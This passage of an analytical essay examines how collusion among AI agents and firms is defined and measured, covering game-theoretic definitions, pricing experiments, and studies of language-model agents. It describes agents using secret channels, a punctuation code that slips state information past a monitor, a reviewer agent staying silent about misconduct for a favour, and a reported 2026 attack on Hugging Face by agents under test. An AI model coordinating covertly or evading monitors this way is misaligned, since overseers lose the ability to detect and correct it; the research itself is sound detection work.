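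The formal version uses a *partially observable stochastic game*, in which several agents act at the same time over many steps and each sees only part of what is going on. An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. A *joint policy*, written *π*, contains one policy for each agent, and *U*<sup>i</sup>(*π*) is the payoff that agent *i* can expect under it. To apply the definition, one picks at least two colluders, *C*, and at least one victim, *V*, with no agent in both groups. A joint policy *π*′ is then *weakly collusive* relative to another joint policy *π* if and only if

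- *U*<sup>j</sup>(*π*′) > *U*<sup>j</sup>(*π*) for every colluder *j* in *C*, and
- *U*<sup>i</sup>(*π*′) < *U*<sup>i</sup>(*π*) for every victim *i* in *V*.

It is *strongly collusive* if, in addition, both *π* and *π*′ are Nash equilibria.

In the pricing example, the customers must be players in the game for their losses to count. High prices are then weakly collusive relative to competition, because both firms gain and the customers lose. If the firms meet only once, high prices are not strongly collusive, because each firm could gain by undercutting. If there is an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one, two firms that play grim expect 15 each, compared with 5 under constant competition, and their customers expect −30, compared with 0. Constant competition and mutual grim play are both equilibria of the repeated game, so the firms' behaviour is also strongly collusive.

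Whether behavior counts as collusive depends on what it is compared with. Two shops that charge any price are weakly collusive relative to a world in which they give away their stock, since the shops are better off and their customers are worse off. The strong version excludes this comparison, because giving away stock is not an equilibrium for shops that want a profit.

Neither version weighs gains against losses. If two agents gain 100 each and a third loses 1, the two have colluded against the third. This is true even if thousands of others benefit too, because those others do not have to belong to either group.

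Rose and colleagues object that the definition brings intention back in, since it requires a known payoff for every agent, and it is unclear whether language models have coherent preferences. In their view, what matters is whether agents harm other agents or outside parties, as judged by whoever operates the system. Their example is the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The attack harmed Hugging Face, but they say it left no agent worse off and none obviously better off, except in terms of the goals that OpenAI had set for the test.

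This objection is only partly convincing. A regulator can use a firm's profit as its payoff without claiming that the firm's pricing program wants anything. But if an agent has no obvious equivalent of profit, someone has to choose a measure of benefit for it, and whether its behavior counts as collusion may depend on that choice.

### Broken rules and unwanted cooperation

Several recent AI papers define collusion in terms of what a system's designer wanted. Ren and colleagues define it as secret coordination in which agents depart from the designer's intended rules to subvert the system's goals and benefit at others' expense. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) similarly refers to secret collaboration that violates the designer's rules, protocols or intended objectives. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) treats collusion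 as a coordinated departure from prescribed rules or norms, secret or not, that gives the agents an advantage at others' expense.

*Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* defines collusion still more broadly, as an agent's failure to keep to its assigned role as a result of interacting with other agents. This definition requires neither a joint benefit nor a victim. If one agent tricked another into revealing a password, the tricked agent would count as colluding, although most people would say it had been deceived.

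These definitions suit a platform or laboratory test whose designer has said what the agents should do. They work less well if the designer wants a harmful outcome. Suppose a company designs a pricing tool to keep hotel prices high and sells it to every hotel in a town. When the tools raise prices together, they do what their designer intended. Under these definitions, they are colluding only if the relevant system is the hotel market, and it is hard to say who designed that market or what its rules are.

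The simplest definition of collusion, used by Hammond and colleagues, is "unwanted cooperation". They note that existing laws may not cover what AI agents do, and that it may be hard to attribute intent to a simple trading program. Their definition does not require that agents break a law or intend to collude.

It also covers agents with identical goals. Collusion usually involves parties who are tempted to compete, as the two firms are. But one AI agent might write code that another has to approve, when both have the goal of getting the code into use. Neither has any reason to betray the other, so they need no rewards or punishments, and Harrington's definition doesn't fit them. But the developer was relying on the second agent to reject bad code, and does not want the two to cooperate. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, these agents are jointly misaligned.

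Defining collusion as "unwanted" cooperation doesn't specify who must object to it. Hammond and colleagues write of settings where "we do not want agents cooperating", but the people affected may disagree about which settings those are. For example, sellers who cooperate to keep prices high want an arrangement that their customers oppose.

### From definitions to measurements

Economists often measure collusion by comparing firms' profits with what they would earn under competition and under monopoly. The Collusion Index in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* follows the work of Calvano and colleagues, who tested whether simple learning programs would come to charge high prices. Their measure is

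(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

where each figure is the profit per firm. It is 0 if the firms compete fully and 1 if they earn as much as a monopoly would. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two firms that keep prices high score (3 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 1. If one of them undercuts the other, the average profit is 2.5 and the score is still 0.75, although one firm is exploiting its rival. A high score therefore does not establish that the firms are rewarding and punishing each other, or even that both are gaining.

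*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) bases its measurements on the definition by Foxabbott and colleagues. Four language-model agents play a game, and one of them may accept a tool that it can share with a single partner. In Liar's Bar, for example, a secret channel lets partners tell each other which cards they hold. The baseline policy *π* is play without the tool, and *π*′ is play with it. Zeng and Rudzicz check whether the partners' results improve under *π*′ while the other players' get worse. This tests only for weak collusion. To test for strong collusion, they would also have to show that no agent could do better by changing its policy, which is very hard to establish for a language model.

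Willingness to collude is measured separately, as how often an agent accepts the tool when the offer openly describes it as secret and unfair. It can differ greatly from the amount of collusion that follows. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of a secret strategic hint, but only 3 per cent of those offers led to an alliance. It nearly always invited Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be its partner, and Claude always refused.

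If designers have set an objective for a whole group of agents, researchers can measure how far the group falls short of it. *Colosseum* (2026), an auditing framework by Nakamura and colleagues, uses this shortfall, called *regret*. In one of its settings, agents in a classroom use a secret channel to pursue a second objective, delinquency. A group can also fall short through incompetence, and a language model separately judges the agents' messages to each other, which helps distinguish incompetence from collusion.

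Ren and colleagues measured harm directly in simulations of a social network and an online marketplace, normally with 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones. They recorded how ordinary agents responded to what the malicious ones posted or sold, using measures such as likes, reposts, sales and profits. These measures show how successful the malicious group was, but they do not help to identify collusion, because the researchers had decided in advance which agents were malicious and had given them ways to coordinate.

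Shanghai AI Lab also tested groups of agents for fraud. It rated other risks green, yellow or red, but did not give collusion a colour because the capability of a single model is not enough to assess it.

Rose and colleagues let the operator of a system define harm. Every action is either socially beneficial or "self-interested", which in their terms means collusive, and the agents' own preferences play no part in the classification. A group of two or more agents colludes at a given time if it meets these conditions:

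- All its members have communicated with one another by then, directly, through other agents, or by observing one another's past actions.
- All its members take the action that the operator considers harmful, and their communication induces them to do so.

Ideally, the definition of collusion would require proof of cause, meaning that an agent would not have taken the harmful action without a particular message. But researchers cannot always rerun events without the message, so the working definition accepts a correlation between communication and harm. As a result, it may count as collusion a case where two agents talked to each other and then misbehaved for unrelated reasons.

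A monitor also has to consider every group that might be colluding. Among *n* agents there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> − *n* − 1 possible groups of two or more, which is 26 for five agents and more than a million for twenty. Rose and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and combined all the agents' scores into one. The training data were committee discussions in which researchers had told some agents to collude. In a blackjack game with secret signals, the best method for each model separated colluding from honest runs almost perfectly. The probes worked less well when collusion arose without instructions, so they may partly detect the effect of being told to collude.

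*Fig* measures cooperation and *covert coordination* separately. In covert coordination, agents pursue a shared objective through hidden, indirect or unintended signals and conceal this from other players or an overseer. In one game, a sender has to tell a receiver which of two states is true, but a monitor penalises messages that reveal the state. The sender may reply only "Received." or "Received!". The receiver's program treats the exclamation mark as meaning the second state, so the sender can communicate the state through punctuation.

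For each behaviour, the tool records whether a model attempted it, fully carried it out, and achieved the intended result. Language models judge the transcripts, and programmed checks test facts such as the score. If all the applicable checks detect the behaviour, their result overrides the judges' verdict. A negative check does not, because programs miss many things a reader would notice. Across five models, the attempt rate was 79.6 per cent for cooperation and 13.3 per cent for covert coordination. These rates come from different sets of games, so they do not show that a model with a choice between the two would usually choose open cooperation. The definition of covert coordination does not mention a victim, so a high score for it would not show that anyone was harmed.

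### The four cases under each definition

The table applies the definitions to the four cases, treating the people in them as agents where necessary. It assumes that either seller could earn more by undercutting the other once, and that each would respond to a price cut with one of their own.

| Definition | Surprise party | Business partners | AI reviewer | Two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret agreement | Yes | No | No | No |
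| US and EU competition law | No | No | No | Usually no |
| Reward–punishment scheme (Harrington) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Side deal against a principal (Tirole) | No | No | No | No |
| Weak collusion (Foxabbott and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes, if reviewer and human both gain | Yes, relative to competition |
| Strong collusion (Foxabbott and colleagues) | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, if they meet often enough |
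| Departure from the designer's rules or aims | No | No | No | Depends on the designer |
| Unwanted cooperation (Hammond and colleagues) | No | Only if the rivals' wishes count | Only if the reported agent's wishes count | Yes, if the customers' wishes count |
| Communication and operator-defined harm (Rose and colleagues) | No | No, unless the operator objects | No, unless the operator objects | Yes, if the operator considers high prices harmful |
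| Covert coordination (*Fig*) | Yes | No | No | No |

A surprise party counts as covert coordination, and as collusion in the plain dictionary sense, because the friends planning it have an agreement and keep it secret. A definition that requires an illegal or deceitful purpose may still include it, since the friends mean to deceive someone for a while. The definitions that exclude it mostly do so because the party harms nobody.

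The business partners collude in the weak sense because they gain and their rivals lose, which is true of most successful businesses. They can also collude in the strong sense. Suppose the plan improves only if both partners work on it, the work costs each partner 1, and a better plan earns each partner 3. They get 2 each if both work and 0 each if neither does, and a partner who works alone gets −1. Working together and doing nothing are both equilibria, so if the better plan takes customers from a rival, the partners have colluded in the strong sense. If either could profitably improve the plan alone, doing nothing would not be an equilibrium, and their work would be collusive only in the weak sense.

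A definition of collusion that excludes the partners needs a rule about which losses count. Competition law has such a rule: it protects competition but does not protect every competitor from losing customers. The formal definition does not distinguish a rival who loses a fair contest from a customer who pays a price fixed by a cartel.

In the AI reviewer example, the victim is the agent that misbehaved. If the human gains from the report and the reviewer earns a reward for it, both are better off than if the reviewer had kept quiet, and the reported agent is worse off. If that agent instead offers the reviewer a favour worth more than the reward, silence is weakly collusive relative to reporting, and the human is the victim. Whether reporting or silence counts as collusion therefore depends on which benefits the reviewer more. Tirole's definition avoids this result because it counts only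 deals against the principal as collusion, and a report to the principal is never such a deal.

The reviewer can also satisfy the strong version. If the misconduct has already happened, silence can be an equilibrium, because the reviewer may have no reason to write reports if the human never reads them, and the human may have no reason to look for reports if the reviewer never writes any. Reporting can also be an equilibrium.

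The definitions disagree mainly about whether the two sellers must communicate to collude. The sellers have no agreement, so they are not colluding in the dictionary sense and are usually within the law. Harrington counts them as colluding because each keeps its prices high to avoid punishment. Rose and colleagues require communication, and argue that agents without it are only coordinating or cooperating. But they count observing another agent's past actions as communication, and each seller can see the other's prices. They would therefore also count the sellers as colluding, provided that the operator considers high prices harmful.

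The designer-based definitions give no single answer on whether the sellers are colluding. If a platform requires sellers to set their prices independently, it may be unclear whether reacting to a rival's published price breaks the rule. If the platform's aim is low prices, the sellers are working against that aim even if they break no rule. Ren and colleagues also require secrecy. This is hard to reconcile with their inclusion of tacit coordination, because these sellers show their prices to everyone and may have no arrangement to hide.

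## Is collusion a kind of cooperation?

Most definitions of collusion describe agents who work together and gain by doing so. The same description fits cooperation as the founders of cooperative AI define it, which suggests a short argument:

1. To cooperate is to act together in a way that improves the joint welfare of those acting.
2. Colluders act together in a way that improves their joint welfare.
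3. Therefore, colluders cooperate.

If the argument is sound, the harm that colluders do to other people may be an excellent reason to stop them, but it does not show that they failed to cooperate.

### Who accepts the argument

Dafoe and colleagues accept the first premise, writing that greater cooperation improves the welfare of the cooperating agents "by definition". They treat harm to anyone else as a second-order effect. They also accept the second premise, at least for auctions, where they say buyers or sellers can "cooperate by colluding to set prices".

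In the next paragraph, however, they put the word in quotation marks when they list kinds of anti-social "cooperation" that productive societies forbid. Their examples include students who share answers during an exam and peer reviewers who ask an author to pay for a favourable review. They seem not to have wanted to use a friendly word for conduct they condemn, but their definition gives no reason to avoid it. The reviewer gets money and the author gets a publication, so their joint welfare improves.

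Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation, so by their definition it is a kind of cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion*, which describes research the foundation would like to fund, similarly uses the phrase "undesired cooperation" for cases where we don't want or don't expect AI agents to work together.

The idea that cooperation can be unwelcome is much older than cooperative AI. In *Trust*, a collection of essays on cooperative relations, Gambetta (1988) studied how a society copes when people generally do not trust each other, with the mafia as his main example. Citing the economist Thomas Schelling, Gambetta says that in some cases the public interest lies in "collapsing rather than building internal trust and cooperation". This claim makes sense for the mafia only if its members cooperate. A detective who offers one of them a shorter sentence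 for testifying against the others is trying to break up their cooperation.

### Must cooperation be good for society?

Someone could reject the first premise and say that people cooperate only when what they do together benefits society as a whole. In everyday speech, "cooperative" is usually praise. The notion of cooperative intelligence has a similar requirement. AI developers might find this requirement convenient, because an agent trained to cooperate in this sense would not help fix prices.

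But the requirement makes cooperation depend on people who take no part in it. Suppose two musicians rehearse a duet every evening, and each gets a payoff of 2. A nurse who works nights and sleeps in the evenings then moves in next door, and the noise gives her a payoff of −5. The social total falls from 4 to −1, so on this view the musicians stop cooperating when she moves in and start again when she goes on holiday, although they play exactly as before and may not know that anyone lives there.

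Requiring cooperation to be good for society also separates cases that have the same explanation. An economist who wants to know why a cartel lasts will look at how often the firms deal with each other and how they retaliate against price cuts. A political scientist will ask much the same questions about an arms treaty. If only the treaty counts as cooperation, the two researchers need another word for what they are both studying. They could call it "coordination", but that raises the same question of whether coordination has to be good for society.

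A definition from social science shows what the first premise does need. Raub, Buskens and Corten (2014) define cooperation by its outcome, which must be a Pareto improvement on the game's solution (the outcome that theory predicts for rational players). It must also be *Pareto-optimal*, which means that no further Pareto improvement is possible. In the game between two firms with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, high prices meet both conditions, because each firm gets 3 instead of 1 and neither can get more without the other getting less.

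If the customers are included as a third player, high prices are no longer a Pareto improvement on competition. By this definition, the firms are then not cooperating, even though they charge the same prices as in the two-player game.

The first premise avoids this problem if "those acting" means the people who take part in the decision. The customers pay the high price but don't take part in the decision to charge it. Only the firms are acting together, whether or not the matrix includes the customers' losses.

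### Do colluders need a shared intention?

The philosopher Michael Bratman argues in *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992) that people who cooperate respond to each other's intentions and actions, commit themselves to the joint activity, and are willing to support each other's part in it. For example, two people who cooperate in painting a house agree on a colour, adjust to each other's pace, and hold the ladder when the other needs it. If they just happened to paint opposite sides at the same time, they would not be cooperating, even if the house turned out equally well.

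Improving joint welfare is neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation in Bratman's sense, so the first premise is not a good definition of it. Two friends who share a plan to keep smoking, and support each other in it, are cooperating even though they may both end up worse off. Two strangers who both leave for work early may spare each other a traffic jam, but they aren't cooperating because they have no shared plan.

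Bratman's conditions do not help someone who wants to deny that colluders cooperate, because they do not mention outsiders. Managers who meet in secret to fix prices can share an intention, follow each other's moves closely and stick to the plan. Mutual support is a harder condition for them to meet. If a fire closes one firm's factory, a real partner would help it recover, while the other members of a typical cartel might be glad to take its customers. But some willingness to help may be enough, and a firm that would warn the others about an inspection has at least some.

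Bratman's account does separate collusion from cooperation when nobody has made a plan. In what economists call tacit collusion, two sellers keep their prices high only because each fears the other's reaction. They are responsive to each other, but they may have no joint activity to which both are committed, so in Bratman's sense they are not cooperating.

His conditions are hard to apply to AI agents because it is unclear whether a pricing program intends anything. Other parts of his account are easier to test. A researcher can change one program's prices and see whether the other program responds, or give one program a problem and see whether the other helps. Even if the programs passed both tests, someone could still deny that they shared an intention. The founding definition of cooperative AI avoids this dispute because it is based on welfare, but it sometimes counts agents as cooperating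 when a philosopher would say that they only fit together well.

### Can sellers cooperate without a word?

The second premise is that colluders act together. Tacit colluders are the obvious problem case, and their prices may not reveal that they are colluding. *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020) gives a hypothetical example of three sellers who would each charge between $5 and $10 if they acted independently, depending on costs and other things an observer cannot see. If they colluded, they would charge between $8 and $13, so a price of $8.75 fits both cases.

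Suppose that every price in a range is equally likely and that the sellers' costs are unrelated. An independent seller is then just as likely as a colluding one to charge $8.75, so that price is not evidence of either. But an observer who saw a price above $10 would know that the sellers were colluding. Each colluder has a 0.4 chance of staying at or below $10, so the chance that all three do is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent. An observer who sees all three prices will therefore usually detect the collusion, unless the colluders anticipate this and decide never to charge more than $10.

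Whether tacit colluders act together therefore depends on how they choose their prices. If acting together requires a joint plan, sellers who only watch each other do not act together, and the second premise is false for them. They do act together if each seller only has to choose its strategy based on how the others will respond.

The looser reading fits the way cooperative AI researchers use the word. Dafoe and colleagues give tit-for-tat, the rule of copying the other player's last move, as an example of a norm that can sustain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players can follow it without making an agreement. If they are cooperating when they follow it to limit arms, then two sellers who follow it to set prices are cooperating too.

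A harder case involves agents that cannot watch each other. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI agents may often meet others very similar to themselves, for example because they run on the same model. Suppose two shops use copies of one pricing program, and the copies play a single round with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each copy might reason that the other will probably make the same choice, so keeping its own price high is a sign that the other will too. Hofstadter called this reasoning *superrationality*.

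Let *r* be the probability that the other copy makes the same choice. A copy that reasons this way expects 3*r* from a high price and *r* + 5(1 − *r*) = 5 − 4*r* from a price cut. The high price looks better when *r* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Evidential decision theorists, who judge an act partly by what it indicates about the world, accept this reasoning. Causal decision theorists reply that neither copy's choice affects the other's, so each still does better by cutting its price.

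If both copies keep their prices high, the shops gain and the customers lose, as they would with a cartel. But the copies exchange no messages, cannot see each other's prices and cannot retaliate. Saying that they act together greatly stretches the phrase. Two people who each stay at home because they read the same weather forecast do not act together either, although, unlike them, each copy reasons about the other. Anyone who counts such cases as collusion must either widen the idea of acting together or accept that some collusion is not cooperation.

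### Colluders who gain nothing

Colluders can also fail to improve their joint welfare. Two firms may agree on high prices just before a new competitor enters the market and takes most of their customers. Each firm ends up with 0.5, but would have had 1 if it had kept its price low. Most people, and most courts, would still say that the firms had colluded. The second premise can allow for this if it refers to the gain the colluders expect rather than the gain they get. The first premise then needs the same change, which seems harmless because people who work together on a failed project have still cooperated.

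Deciding what to compare the gain with is harder. Dafoe and colleagues' list of forbidden "cooperation" also includes policymakers who solicit personal payments. Suppose an official asks an applicant for 4 in return for a permit that is supposed to be free and is worth 10 to the applicant. Compared with having no permit, the applicant gains 6 and the official gains 4, so both are better off and the deal looks like cooperation. Compared with an honest office, the applicant loses 4 and the official gains 4, so the deal looks like extortion.

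Dafoe and colleagues distinguish cooperation from coercion partly on the ground that coercion does not guarantee a gain for everyone involved. To apply that distinction here, we have to decide that the applicant was entitled to the permit without paying. Suppose instead that the applicant had no right to it, and a payment of 4 buys permission to build on a flood plain. Both parties then do better than they would with an honest office, and the victims are the people who later lose their homes.

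AI agents raise another difficulty, since they may not have any welfare to improve. In their discussion of conflict, Hammond and colleagues use "welfare" to mean how far a group of agents achieves its objectives, and they explicitly exclude well-being. If the second premise uses the word this way, two pricing programs can improve their joint welfare without feeling anything, as long as their objective is profit.

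This still leaves out agents whose joint behaviour serves no objective. Suppose one agent writes code and another reviews it, and the reviewer has learned from its training to be agreeable. It approves everything the first agent writes, including code that fails to do what either of them was asked to do. The agents have gained nothing by any measure, so by the first premise they did not cooperate, and it is more natural to say that the reviewer is bad at its job. The phrase "unwanted cooperation" might seem to fit because the developer did not want the agents to get along in this way.

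A weaker version of the argument still holds despite these cases. Agents cooperate when they respond to one another and expect to achieve more of their objectives than they would under some stated alternative. Most of what people call collusion fits this description, but identical programs that never interact and agents that gain nothing do not.

### Is collusion just cooperation that we dislike?

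In 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, people interested in AI safety debated what collusion means. One view was that collusion is simply cooperation that we don't like. We want AI agents to divide up a large programming task, and we don't want them to help each other cheat on a test, but the agents may behave very similarly in both cases. On this view, researchers will not find a neutral property that all collusion shares.

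Taken literally, dislike is a poor test of collusion. A shopkeeper may hate to see two rivals share a delivery van to save fuel, but sharing it isn't collusion. Collusion can also occur without anyone disliking it, since customers who never learn about a cartel have no feelings about it but still pay the higher price. The test is more plausible if it is based on what people would object to if they knew the facts, but we would still have to specify which people, and whether every objection counts.

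Other participants thought that collusion had a clearer meaning, and one suggested test was secrecy. Agents that cheat would have a reason to hide their messages from outsiders, but agents that share a programming task would not. People with different interests can apply this test and get the same answer. It also explains why a monitor that reports another agent to its human overseer is not colluding with the human. The monitor can be open about what it is doing, whereas an agreement to keep quiet about the misconduct works only if the human does not know about the agreement.

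Secrecy is too broad a test for collusion. A company's director may hire a security expert to try to break into its offices and not warn the guards. The director and the expert have a secret agreement, but its purpose is to help the company. An AI agent that refused all secret agreements would also refuse to keep a patient's medical history confidential.

Defining collusion by secrecy also leaves out too much. The agents in the Hugging Face attack seldom tried to hide from humans, yet many people described them as colluding. Secrecy may still be a useful warning sign while people can shut down AI agents they catch misbehaving, but it would lose that value if agents became powerful enough to ignore us.

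Another suggestion was that collusion is cooperation that society disapproves of. When two friends improve a business plan, other businesses may lose customers, but society regards this as fair competition. When the friends plan a burglary, society disapproves and people call it collusion. This definition can also cover plans with no victim, since societies prohibit some acts that harm nobody.

Social disapproval explains how people use the word "collusion" better than secrecy does, but it can change while the conduct stays the same. Britain's Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 prohibited workers from joining together to demand higher wages, until Parliament repealed them in 1824. Workers who agree not to accept less than a certain wage do what two firms do when they agree not to undercut each other. If disapproval is what makes an agreement collusion, a meeting of weavers could be collusion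 one year and ordinary cooperation the next. That may satisfy a historian, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether the law was right.

A third answer was that collusion is cooperation contrary to human values. Unlike the test of social disapproval, this definition allows for a whole society being mistaken, so the weavers may never have been guilty of collusion. It is also no vaguer than the definition of AI alignment, which also refers to what humans want. However, a price agreement often involves only humans, and they want different things. The firms want profits and the customers want to save money. Calling the agreement contrary to human values means taking the customers' side. There may be good reasons to do so, but the definition does not include them.

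### Does a viewpoint make the word arbitrary?

All of these answers except secrecy make collusion depend on somebody's interests or values, but this does not make the word arbitrary. Whether a plant is a weed also depends on what the gardener is trying to grow. Once people know that a field is for wheat, they can still check a gardener's claim that it is full of weeds.

The customers' loss from a price agreement does not depend on anyone's opinion. If competition would have left them 6 better off, the firms would be wrong to deny it, though they may care less about it. People can disagree about how much the loss matters and whether that is enough to call the agreement collusion.

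Collusion, like a weed, is defined partly by being unwelcome, and this matters for research. No gene makes a plant a weed, and a weedkiller that spares wheat works because of some other difference between wheat and the plants around it. Similarly, a program trained to detect collusion may learn to recognise hidden messages, retaliation against price cuts, or phrases that often appear when agents plan to cheat. These are real properties of what agents do, but none of them is the same as being unwelcome. The cues that made the detector successful may therefore also cause it to raise an alarm about two agents keeping a legitimate trade secret.

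Two researchers can also disagree about whether a group of agents colluded without either being wrong, because they may define collusion differently. One may report collusion because the agents ignored their instructions, while another reports none because nobody was harmed. Readers who assume both mean the same thing by "collusion" will think the reports conflict.

### Naming both groups

Speakers can prevent such misunderstandings by naming, in every claim about cooperation, both the agents who cooperate and the people or agents whose welfare they are counting. "The firms cooperated" becomes "the firms cooperated with each other, and their customers lost by it". The permit example shows that speakers also need to say what any gain is measured against.

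| Who cooperates | Who else is counted | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms that keep prices high | Their customers | Competition | The firms gain 4, the customers lose 6 |
| Two states that limit their arms | Other countries | An arms race | The states gain 4, other countries gain 4 |
| Two musicians who rehearse | The nurse next door | Silence | The musicians gain 4, the nurse loses 5 |
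| An official and an applicant who pays for a free permit | Nobody | No permit | They gain 10 between them |
| An official and an applicant who pays for a free permit | Nobody | An honest office | The official gains 4, the applicant loses 4 |

An economist who calls a cartel cooperative and a customer who does not could both accept the first row. The format also exposes incomplete claims. If a developer advertises an AI agent as "highly cooperative", a buyer can ask whom the agent cooperates with and who might lose as a result. An agent that shares information freely with every other agent could be cooperating at its owner's expense.

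The table cannot show which rows describe wrongdoing, because it lists only gains and losses. Wrongdoing also depends on what people are entitled to, which is a matter of ethics and law. The musicians' rehearsal has almost the same figures as the price agreement, but few people would call it collusion. Most would say that people may make some noise at home in the evening, and that the nurse can ask them to stop. Business partners who win customers from their rivals differ from the two firms that agreed on prices in a similar way. The rivals had no right to keep those customers, while the two firms' customers had some claim to a market in which sellers compete.

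The speaker also chooses whom to list, just as the person who draws up a payoff matrix does. People with a stake in the agreement have a reason to choose in their own favour. For example, a cartel's spokesman could truthfully say that high prices benefited the firms' employees, and not mention the customers.

### A hard case: agreeing to slow down AI

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that AI companies coordinate the pace of progress. In a simplified version of that idea, two leading companies would agree to wait a year before training more powerful models.

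Such an agreement has the structure of a cartel that limits output. Each company would most like to go ahead while the other waits, and both prefer waiting together to racing. Their payoffs could again be 5, 3, 1 and 0, so the agreement gives them 4 more in total than a race would. Their customers have to use older models for a year and lose, say, 6. If these were the only effects, the agreement would be no different from the price agreement.

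Supporters of a slowdown also believe that more powerful models might cause a catastrophe, and that the companies could use the extra year to make one less likely. Suppose a catastrophe would reduce the combined payoff of everyone outside the two companies by 1,000 points, in addition to any loss already included in the companies' payoffs. If the agreement lowers the probability of a catastrophe by *d*, the social total changes by 4 − 6 + 1,000*d*. By this measure, the agreement is worth having if *d* is more than 0.2 percentage points.

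| Reduction in the probability of a catastrophe | Expected gain from lower risk | Change in the social total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2 |
| 0.05 percentage points | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.2 percentage points | 2 | 0 |
| 1 percentage point | 10 | +8 |

Nobody can measure *d* precisely, so two people who agree about the companies' incentives, the customers' losses and the meaning of every word can still reach opposite conclusions if one thinks *d* is close to zero and the other thinks it is 1 percentage point.

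Antitrust lawyers have good reasons to be suspicious of the agreement. When large firms have agreed to compete less, it has usually hurt their customers. If chipmakers had agreed decades ago to save money by doing less research, we would have waited longer for fast and cheap computers. The AI companies would also be judging their own case. They have a reason to exaggerate *d*, because a slowdown would save them money and might protect them from newcomers, and outsiders know less about the models than the companies do. Managers who meet to discuss training plans could also easily start to discuss prices.

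In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The US Supreme Court rejected the defence, holding in effect that private competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public. If courts accepted such arguments freely, almost any industry could cite a danger to justify higher prices or lower output.

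The case for a slowdown starts with the way competition rewards firms for giving customers what they want, while people outside the sale have no say. This works well when the buyer and seller bear most of the consequences. But if a powerful model could harm millions of people who never bought it, competing companies may develop it faster than anyone who took those people into account would choose. A company that waits alone loses its customers and makes the world little safer, because its rival goes ahead. So even a company that wants to be careful may need the others to agree to slow down too.

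If the companies race and the danger is real, the harm could also be far greater than the harm from waiting needlessly, and impossible to undo. Waiting needlessly would still deprive customers of a year of better models, and perhaps of a year of medical discoveries, which for some patients would be a permanent loss. Suspicion of cartels is based on long experience with products whose dangers were limited, so it may be a poor guide to a product that could cause a catastrophe.

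Supporters still have to show that an agreement would reduce the risk. If a third company refuses to join and trains a dangerous model, *d* may be close to zero. It could be negative if that company is less careful than the two that waited. The agreement would also do little good if the companies spent the year saving money instead of making their models safer.

The agreement would be easier to defend if the companies tested each other's models for weaknesses or shared safety research without limiting what they sell. They could also ask a government to set the pace for everyone, so that they no longer decide among themselves how much to compete. The government would be in a better position than the companies to weigh customers' losses and the risks to everyone else, although the companies might still persuade it to protect them from newcomers. It would also have to estimate *d*, and much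 of its information about the models would come from the companies that build them.

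## Which recorded behaviour of AI agents is collusion?

Researchers have recorded AI agents keeping prices high, agreeing on price floors by email, making private plans inside a team and attacking a company together. People have called all of these collusion. The pricing experiments are the oldest and in some ways the easiest to classify, because economists can calculate what the sellers would have earned by competing.

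### How two learning programs came to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two programs sell similar products to simulated customers. The programs could not exchange messages, and nobody told them to cooperate or punish each other. Each used *Q-learning*, a simple method in which a program keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each choice.

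A program could charge any of 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. It remembered only the two prices from the previous round. There are 15 × 15 = 225 such pairs, and 15 possible prices to charge after each, so the table had 3,375 entries. After every round, the program corrected the entry for the price it had just charged:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit this round + *δ* × best estimate for the next round)

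Here *α* sets how far one result moves the estimate, and *δ* sets how much the next round's profit counts compared with this round's.

A game with two prices and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows what such a correction can do. If the next round counts 80 per cent as much as this one and the rival follows the grim rule, keeping the price high is worth 15 in the long run. The program starts with an estimate of 15 for cutting its price as well, which is too high. It tries a cut and earns 5, but the rival then charges the low price for good, so the program can expect at most 5 from the next round on. The cut was worth 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 9. If *α* is 0.15, the estimate for cutting falls to 0.85 × 15 + 0.15 × 9 = 14.1. Keeping the price high now has the higher estimate, and each further experiment will bring the estimate for cutting closer to 9.

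The rival in this example punishes from the start, but in the experiment both programs had to learn to do so. They began by choosing prices almost entirely at random, then gradually experimented less and chose the price with the highest estimate more often. This made each program more predictable, so the other's estimates came to reflect how it reacted to particular prices. In the small game, a program facing a rival that will stay at the low price gets 5 in the long run by matching it and 4 by charging the high price for one more round. Punishing is therefore more profitable, and a program can learn to do it without any concept of punishment.

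Calvano and colleagues stopped each run when neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds. On their profit scale, where 0 is full competition and 1 is monopoly, the two programs averaged between about 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the settings for learning and experimenting. In the main setting, the average was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

High profits alone would not satisfy Harrington's definition, so the researchers also tested for punishment. After the programs had finished learning, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in the next round. Both prices returned to their earlier level over the following rounds, and the program that was forced to cut its price usually lost more than it gained from the cut.

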